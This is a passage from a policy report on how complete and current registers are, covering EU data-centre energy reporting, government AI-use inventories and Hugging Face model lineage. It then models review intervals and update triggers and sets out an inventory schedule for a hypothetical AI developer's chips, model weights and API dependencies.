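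Counting sites can also hide how much of the industry is missing. Green Web Foundation's *An E.E.D. update* points out that about 70% of German sites reported, but together used only 4.6 terawatt-hours (TWh). A German ministry estimated 20 TWh for the whole country. The foundation infers that the 30% of sites that didn't report used the other three-quarters of that total. This is probably too strong, because the ministry's figure was for the following year and included small installations with no duty to report. Even so, the reports clearly covered a far smaller share of energy use than of sites.

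The Netherlands has published more detail than any other member state, so its later returns are the best guide to what has improved. For 2024, 104 Dutch data centres reported, 24 more than the year before, according to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). The institute compared this with three outside lists of 184, 194 and 289 sites. Coverage was therefore between 36% and 57%, depending on which list is most accurate. But 27% of the sites that reported, with 48% of the floor space, gave no energy use figures.

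A journalists' investigation found 186 Dutch data centres above the threshold in late 2025, of which only 44 had public electricity figures, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. Using 186 as the total gives three quite different answers to the question of how complete the Dutch register is:

- 56% of sites filed a report
- about 41% filed one with energy figures
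- 24% have electricity figures that the public can see

The latest review, Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), found persistent problems with data quality in the second round, and found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the round. More Dutch sites are reporting, but the data is still unreliable.

Progress is hard to measure from EU-wide totals. Reported electricity use rose 26% to 20.7 TWh in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană este acuzată că ascunde consumul uriaș de energie și apă*, a Romanian summary of a Politico article. This implies about 16.4 TWh for 2024, or 24% of the 68 TWh that IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) gives for all EU data centres that year. Some of the increase may have come from sites that hadn't reported before, so it doesn't show how fast consumption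 grew or how much coverage improved.

Once people start quoting a register's total, they also tend to forget that the register is incomplete. IO+ describes the EU's proposed energy labels as applying to roughly 770 facilities that have to report. But 770 is the number that did report in the first round, and some of those were below the reporting threshold.

The Commission could now make a better estimate using *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). Published on 3 December, it covers about 2,900 data centres in 32 countries, around 800 of which are still only planned. The Commission could match the active EU sites by name against its own database and apply the two-list formula. The lists wouldn't be fully independent, because the journalists' sources included operators' declarations and national databases. Outsiders can't do the matching because the Commission keeps the data on individual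 sites confidential.

### Government uses of AI

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the AI inventories that 20 agencies had compiled for fiscal year 2022. Five agencies gave complete information on every use they listed. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as entries that didn't state whether a use was still in development. Two agencies had listed things they later decided weren't AI. The inventories contained about 1,200 uses, about 200 of them in operation, according to Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules*.

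These results describe the quality of the entries. To estimate coverage, GAO would have needed a separate list of what each agency was using, such as one drawn from contracts or cloud bills.

GAO's 2026 review of the Small Business Administration (SBA) was much narrower, but it did find missing records. The SBA published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, all at an early stage, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. In 2024 Senator Joni Ernst asked why the SBA hadn't reported certain uses, when its officials had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programmes (ExecutiveGov). She was in effect using the officials' statements as a second list. The SBA has improved by publishing an inventory, but a review of one agency can't show whether the 15 agencies with faulty entries have corrected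 them.

UK public bodies publish records describing the algorithms they use, under a standard that began in 2022 and later became compulsory for central government. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 36 new records over a few months, 26 of them from central government and its agencies. By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* counts 136 from 73 public bodies.

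The number of UK records has grown, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many there should be. An average of fewer than two records per body looks low for organisations the size of a government department, but it doesn't prove omissions, because some tools are exempt or outside the standard's scope. The government's evaluation in March 2026 looked at whether the records increased public understanding and trust (Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*). A coverage review could start by checking how many of the algorithms named in contract notices and answers to Parliament have a record.

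Researchers in Australia looked for the AI transparency statements that government bodies have to publish and found none for 30 bodies that might be in scope, as Region (2026) reported. The agency in charge of the policy replied that some of the 30 were exempt. Until the researchers and the agency agree on which bodies the policy covers, they will get different coverage figures from the same search.

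### Lineage on Hugging Face

Uploaders to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, so researchers can count how often this information is missing. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models more compactly, covers all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026. Of these, 74.2% had no lineage information. The share was 54.3%, or about 300,000 repositories, among the most popular fifth, and more than 88% among the less popular models that make up most of the site.

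*modelDNA* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Horwitz and colleagues put the share without a documented parent at more than 60%. The two studies may have counted different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that documentation got worse. There is no sign of improvement either, although Hugging Face has asked volunteers to add the missing information by hand.

Blank fields are an imperfect measure of missing lineage. A model trained from scratch has no parent to name, so 74.2% is too high an estimate of the omissions. But some completed fields are wrong. *TensorDex* notes that users often copy the information from another repository or edit it in ways that break the true lineage.

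Someone has to look at the models to find those errors. The *modelDNA* software samples a model's weights and compares them with samples from possible parents. Its designers considered falsely reporting a link worse than missing a real one, so a negative result doesn't prove that two models are unrelated.

Software can also guess the missing information. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a tool that predicts five fields, including how a model was made from its parent. For that field, it improved accuracy by 31.4% over simpler methods. It also gives an answer for every model, whereas the simpler methods gave none in up to 16.6% of cases. A site that used it could therefore report 100% coverage without anyone having confirmed anything new. Predicted values need a label and shouldn't count as confirmed until someone has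 checked them.

### Why records are missing

The reviews give several explanations for missing records, some with much more evidence than others. In this table, a "documented" cause is one that reviewers or reporters found in at least one case, and a "possible" cause is one that fits the facts but nobody has tested.

| Cause | US agencies | UK records | EU data centres | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
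| Unclear definitions | Documented | Possible | Documented | Possible |
| No penalty | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Nobody responsible | Documented | Possible | Documented | Possible |
| Exemptions | Documented | Documented | Documented | Doesn't apply; the field is optional |
| Reluctance to disclose | Possible | Possible | Documented | Possible |

Unclear definitions have produced wrong entries. According to Biometric Update, GAO's main concern about the 2022 inventories was that the federal government had no common definition of AI. That helps explain why two agencies listed things that weren't AI. In the EU, the consultants thought one measure of server capacity was too vague to describe machines with GPUs. It is less clear how many records are missing because of unclear definitions, since someone who decides that a system isn't AI leaves no trace of the decision.

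The SBA provides the best evidence that nobody was responsible. It had an internal inventory in 2024 but didn't publish it, which it blamed on poor documentation and staff turnover. GAO recommended that the agency define who does what, and the agency agreed. Many European data centre operators have a related problem because they rent space to other companies, which hold much of the data that the operators have to report.

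Exemptions deliberately keep some records out of a register. When GAO studied how 12 agencies used generative AI in 2025, it could review inventories from only 11, because the Department of Defense was exempt (GAO). UK guidance lets public bodies withhold details that could harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, among other reasons. The reviews don't show how many records are missing because of these exemptions.

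Reluctance to disclose is well documented among large technology companies in the Netherlands. Of the 104 sites that reported, 27 left crucial fields blank, and American companies owned 24 of those 27 (BeBeez). Google said it doesn't share such data because of business confidentiality. Investigate Europe found that the industry had pushed for the EU's confidentiality clause. The Green Web Foundation suspects that the largest German operators are also holding back, but this is conjecture without the names of the missing sites. The causes GAO found point to disorganisation at the SBA, so any suggestion that the agency was hiding its fraud-detection software is also conjecture.

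Some of the EU's early gaps arose because the scheme was new, operators had trouble uploading data for many sites at once, and Germany and the Netherlands sent their figures late. Ireland missed the first two rounds of national reporting (The Journal).

The effect of penalties is the hardest to judge. The Dutch government received blank forms or nothing from Microsoft and Google and has no legal means of demanding the figures, according to Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume*. A fine would probably help, but none of the reviews compares similar registers with and without one. The UK published many more records after it made them compulsory, though other things may have changed at the same time.

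The Netherlands could learn why figures are missing by giving its energy agency the power to demand them. If companies then supplied the figures within a few weeks, they must have had them all along. Better meters and clearer instructions would do more good than a fine for companies that still couldn't supply them.

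## Setting review dates and update triggers

Records go out of date when chips move, servers load new models or vendors change suppliers. Staff can catch these changes by reviewing entries on fixed dates or by using update triggers, which are events that require someone to update a record immediately. Most inventories need both, because scheduled reviews can find changes late and triggers miss changes that nobody reports.

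### How quickly records go stale

Suppose that entries change at a steady rate r per month and that each review corrects every error. The share that is stale T months after a review is:

share stale = 1 − e^(−rT)

The average over the whole interval between reviews is:

average share stale = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

At a rate of 0.1, about one entry in ten changes each month.

| Review | Stale on average | Stale just before the next review |
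|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 1% | 2% |
| Monthly | 5% | 10% |
| Quarterly | 14% | 26% |
| Yearly | 42% | 70% |

If a company reviewed such a register every January, more than half the entries would be wrong by August.

A spot check gives a rough estimate of the rate, r. If 34 of 40 randomly chosen entries are still right three months after a review, r is −ln(0.85) ÷ 3, or about 0.05 a month. With such a small sample, the true rate could be from 0.02 to 0.11 a month.

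Entries usually change at different rates. If half of them change at a rate of 0.2 a month and the other half never change, the average is still 0.1, but 45% would be stale after a year instead of 70%. All the stale entries would be in the fast-changing half, where they would make up 91% of the total. It makes sense to sort entries by how fast they change and spend most of the reviewing time on the fast ones.

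### Choosing a review interval

Frequent reviews cost staff time, and infrequent ones leave more wrong entries for someone to act on. As long as only a small share goes stale between reviews, the total cost is lowest at:

best interval = √(2 × cost of checking an entry ÷ (r × cost of leaving it wrong for a month))

The expected monthly cost of leaving an entry wrong is the chance that someone will need it that month multiplied by the cost of the resulting mistake. If there is one chance in 1,000 each month that someone will need the entry for an API dependency, and a mistake would then cost $100,000, leaving it wrong costs an average of $100 a month. These figures, like the others in this table, are assumptions.

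| | Chips in racks | Serving copies of weights | API dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per entry per month | 0.01 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Cost of checking one entry | $2 | $0.001 | $50 |
| Cost of leaving it wrong for a month | $3 | $100 | $100 |
| Best interval | 11.5 months | 1.6 hours | 3.2 months |
| Stale on average | 6% | 0.5% | 14% |

Chips in racks seldom change, and a technician has to walk to each server to check them. A serving copy of a model's weights may last only a week, but checking it with software takes almost no effort. API dependencies are the hardest to keep current because they change fairly often and someone has to ask the owner to confirm them.

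Because the formula takes a square root, errors in the estimated cost of a wrong entry change the interval less than proportionally. If the estimate is four times too high, the interval comes out half as long as it should be. But very different purposes still lead to different intervals. An export-control agency might put the cost of a wrong chip entry at $300 a month instead of $3, and its best interval would then be about five weeks.

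An item's price is a poor guide to the harm that losing track of it could do. US Treasury inspectors found that the IRS couldn't account for 594 devices assigned to staff who had left in 2025, MeriTalk reported. The devices were worth $274,822, or about $460 each, but nobody had wiped them, and they could contain taxpayers' data.

### Events that should force an update

Triggers let a company review less often. If owners immediately report four out of five changes to their API dependencies, the rate of unnoticed changes falls from 0.1 to 0.02 a month. A quarterly review then leaves 3% of entries stale on average, compared with 14% without triggers.

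US federal security controls, which are catalogued by the US standards agency NIST, also combine reviews with triggers. Control CM-8 requires an organisation to review and update its inventory of system components but lets it choose how often (quoted in *Configuration Management* by FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use). For systems where a breach would do moderate or serious harm, an addition to the control also requires an update whenever staff install, remove or update a component. CSF Tools' *CM-8(1)* explains that people are less likely to record the information properly later. The addition is still in the current release of the catalogue, 5.2.0, which did not change which systems need which controls.

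"Install, remove or update" is too general for an AI developer, which needs to name the events and the people responsible:

| Event | Who notices | Who records it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster switched on | Site operator, from power and network readings | Asset manager | Before the first job |
| Cluster moved | Shipping staff | Asset manager | Before it leaves, and again on arrival |
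| Cluster sold, or its legal owner changes | Finance or legal staff | Asset manager | The day ownership passes |
| Training run nears a compute threshold | Run's owner, from the scheduler's running total | Run's owner, who also tells the legal team | Same day |
| Checkpoint put into service | Release engineer | Release engineer, through the deployment software | Before the first request |
| Weights sent to a partner | Employee requesting the transfer | Weight security team | Before any data moves, and again on arrival |
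| Supplier changes its underlying model | System's owner, from the supplier's notice or a daily test | System's owner | Within one working day |
| Incident | Security staff on duty | Incident lead | Within an hour |
| Person named on an entry leaves or changes jobs | Personnel department | That person's manager | Before the last day in the job |

An alert set at 80% of a 10^25 FLOP threshold can come too late to be much use, because 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would complete the remaining 20% in about three days. Approval of the run's compute budget is a better trigger, because some legal deadlines start when a developer learns that it will cross a threshold. The running total is still worth tracking in case engineers extend a run beyond its budget.

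Suppliers don't always announce a change of model. To detect one, a customer can send the same test questions every day and compare the answers. The answers vary somewhat even when the model stays the same, so the system's owner should look for a shift larger than usual and then ask the supplier whether the model has changed.

After an incident, staff should mark the affected entries "under investigation" and save a copy of the register before correcting anything. Investigators may need to know what the security team believed at the time, as well as what was true.

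Delays in recording changes also make the inventory inaccurate. Technicians who replace 1% of 20,000 chips each month make 200 swaps. If they record each swap three days late, about 20 are missing from the inventory at any time. If they record every swap at the end of the month, an average of about 100 are missing.

### Weekly discovery at US agencies

CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* (2022) is a large-scale test of automatic discovery. Since April 2023 it has required US civilian agencies to search their networks for connected devices every seven days. Agencies must start a scan of those devices for security weaknesses every 14 days and begin sending the results to a central dashboard within 72 hours. If CISA requests a particular search, the agency has 72 hours to start it and seven days from the request to report whatever it has found.

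The directive on asset discovery still appears to be in force. Treasury OIG's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), published in August, used it as a criterion for judging a small agency. That alone is weak evidence, because its list of criteria also includes BOD 19-02, which CISA had revoked in June when it issued BOD 26-04. According to ExecutiveGov, BOD 26-04 replaced two earlier directives. In its notice, CISA (2026) named BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 as the directives it was improving, and didn't mention the one on asset discovery.

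BOD 26-04 also has a stricter rule for everything agencies own that outsiders can reach over the internet. Agencies must continuously identify and tag these assets and update their lists of exposed addresses every quarter, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Weekly discovery would be too slow because a server connected the day after a scan could stay off the list for six days, and the directive gives agencies as little as three days to fix some weaknesses.

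Continuous discovery takes time to set up. Under another directive, BOD 26-02, agencies have two years to introduce it for ageing devices at the edge of their networks, such as routers and firewalls, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*.

Automatic discovery has not made the agencies' inventories reliable. In GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of the monitoring programme that runs the dashboards, 16 of 23 agencies reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. Seven had to correct data by hand before reporting it, three of them every time. Even so, 22 of the 23 agencies said the programme had helped to reduce their exposure to attack.

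A scanner that searches two addressing systems can count the same machine twice, as Open Security Architecture explains. Matching devices by serial number prevents this. GAO recommended setting milestones for fixing the data. CISA's parent department agreed with the recommendation but described data quality as a daily responsibility with no end point. Milestones would still help, because they would show whether the daily work is reducing the number of errors.

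An AI developer could adopt the weekly search for its servers, but the directive leaves out much of what the developer needs to track. It excludes services run by outside suppliers, through which many companies use AI models. It also excludes containers, which are packaged programs that a server can start and stop within seconds. Developers often run serving copies in containers, so a scan that followed the directive would find the server but miss the model on it. The developer has to fill those gaps with lists from the serving software and the API bill.

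The on-demand search is also worth copying, with a shorter deadline. Seven days is too long when a thief may have a model's weights. Once a quarter, a developer could pick a model without warning, ask staff for every location of its weights, and time their response.

### Expiry dates and registration before use

An expiry date makes the owner of an entry, who benefits from it, responsible for keeping it current. Each entry is valid for a fixed period, say 90 days, and the owner gets a reminder before the period ends. If the owner doesn't reconfirm the entry, its status changes to "unconfirmed" and the owner's manager gets a message. The entry stays in the register because the item may still exist.

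Access to non-critical items can expire too. An API key could stop working, or the key server could stop decrypting a researcher's copy of the weights. This reveals forgotten copies quickly, but the same rule could shut down a hospital's service because the person who should have renewed the entry was on holiday. For critical systems, a manager should decide what happens when an entry expires. Spreading expiry dates over the quarter also helps, because if 300 entries all expire on 31 March, their owners will probably approve them without checking.

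Requiring registration before use prevents many missing records. The scheduler refuses a job without a run identifier, the key server decrypts weights only on a registered machine, and the company's API gateway blocks requests from unregistered programs. People then have a reason to register things on time, because they can't use them otherwise.

An engineer may get around such a rule by logging in to a server directly, copying weights that are already decrypted, or paying for a model with a private account. Senior managers can also grant exceptions. The US Marshals Service let one of its systems bypass the Justice Department's IT rules for over a decade, according to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026). In 2023 attackers stole more than 140 gigabytes of data from that system.

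People in a hurry may also type "test" in every field to get past the check. A developer should offer a temporary registration that takes a minute and expires after 24 hours, so that an urgent repair doesn't require a false entry. The developer also needs a plan for when the register breaks down, because otherwise its whole business could stop.

Registration before use does not prevent ghost records, because people can stop using something without reporting it. Expiry dates eventually catch those records. A developer that can adopt only one of the two rules should choose registration for weights, where one unlisted copy can do great harm, and expiry for API dependencies, where old entries accumulate.

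### How review cycles fail

A regular review can still leave out most of an inventory. Every quarter, the US Justice Department checks its list of computer systems, but only those covered by a federal security reporting law. The department's Office of the Inspector General found that this excluded 64% of the roughly 980 unclassified systems in operation. The department last certified the full list in early 2023, after the attack on the Marshals Service, and ten of its components found unrecorded systems. An official described that exercise as a one-time event. If 2% of entries had changed each month since then without being updated, nearly half would have been wrong by November 2025.

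The auditors also examined the records of 21 operating systems and found that only one met every requirement. Many of the faults were minor. The auditors chose the sample by judgement, so the result can't be projected to the whole department.

The Marshals Service's new routine was praised as a model for other components. Each month a security officer and the system's owner go through 17 tasks, sign the checklist and upload it. With 45 systems in operation, that makes 765 tasks a month, and some people will be tempted to copy the previous month's answers.

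Reviewers who copy answers from the last review can leave many stale entries in the inventory. If entries go stale at a rate of 0.1 a month and each quarterly review finds only half of the stale ones, the average share stale settles at 31%, compared with 14% if each review finds them all. Reviewers should have to attach new evidence, such as this month's bill or a fresh scan, and shouldn't see the old answer until they have entered theirs. A manager can also plant ten harmless errors before a review. If the reviewers find only four, they are probably missing many of the real errors too.

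An update trigger works only if someone is responsible for the task it creates. At the US National Archives (NARA), the help desk opens a ticket for the return of equipment when it receives a departing employee's exit form. Someone was also supposed to compare the exit forms with the asset records every month, but NARA OIG's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) found that this hadn't happened from January to April 2025. The written procedures didn't mention the comparison, and nobody had assigned it to a contractor. Matching equipment to the people leaving would have been hard anyway, because 78% of inventory records named no user. Much of this problem dates from 2022, when an earlier contractor left without handing over complete data, so the end of a supplier's contract should also be a trigger.

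The arrival of equipment is just as easy to miss. The US Federal Reserve Board left 677 laptops, worth over $1.4 million, in storage for eight months before adding them to its inventory, according to Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should More Effectively Manage and Secure Its Inventory* (2026). If finance had been required to withhold payment of the supplier's invoice until the serial numbers were in the inventory, the Board would probably have recorded the laptops within weeks.

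Each trigger also needs a deputy who can respond when the person responsible is away. Treasury OIG's contractor found no faults in its evaluation of the small agency, but warned that one person oversaw all of the agency's IT. If that person is ill, nobody handles alerts until they return.

None of these audits measured how many alerts staff ignore, but frequent false alarms could lead staff to ignore them. Suppose a weekly scan of 20,000 chips finds 400 that don't respond, and only two of those are missing. An employee who opens 20 of the alerts has about a 90% chance of finding only dead chips and planned repairs, and may soon stop checking. The IRS had a milder version of this problem when its records listed 1,308 devices as unreturned and staff later located 714 of them.

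Software can remove most false alarms by checking each alert against open repair tickets and announced shutdowns. If that leaves 20 alerts, someone can investigate them all. An alert that nobody acknowledges within a day should go to a manager. A monthly test alert would show whether anyone is reading the alerts.

### A schedule for one developer

A hypothetical developer has 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers, 60 systems that depend on outside models, and 45 copies of weights that it lists individually. Software checks its serving copies in groups. A technician needs ten minutes to check a server, and an owner needs 30 minutes to confirm a dependency and 20 to confirm a copy. Counting the servers once a year and reviewing the dependencies and individually listed copies every quarter takes about 600 hours a year, roughly a third of one person's working time. Investigating discrepancies will take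 additional time.

| When | Task | Responsible | Time to resolve a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Scheduler, key server and API gateway block anything unregistered | Platform team | 24 hours, using a temporary registration |
| At each trigger | Update the entry | Person named in the trigger list, or a deputy | As set for that trigger |
| Hourly | Compare the servers running each model with the log of weight downloads | Serving team | One hour |
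| Daily | Match training runs with the safety monitoring system; send test questions to outside models | Run and system owners | One working day |
| Weekly | Search all networks for servers; make a harmless test copy to check the transfer log | Asset manager; weight security team | One week |
| Monthly | Compare leavers, repairs and deliveries with the inventory; balance chip-hours; send a test alert | Inventory manager | Two weeks |
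| Quarterly | Reconfirm API dependencies and singly listed weights; plant ten errors; time a search for one model's weights | Entry owners; internal auditor | 30 days, then access ends unless a manager extends it |
| Yearly | Count every chip, including spares; check the hashes of preserved models; recalculate change rates and review intervals | Internal auditor; weight security team | One month |
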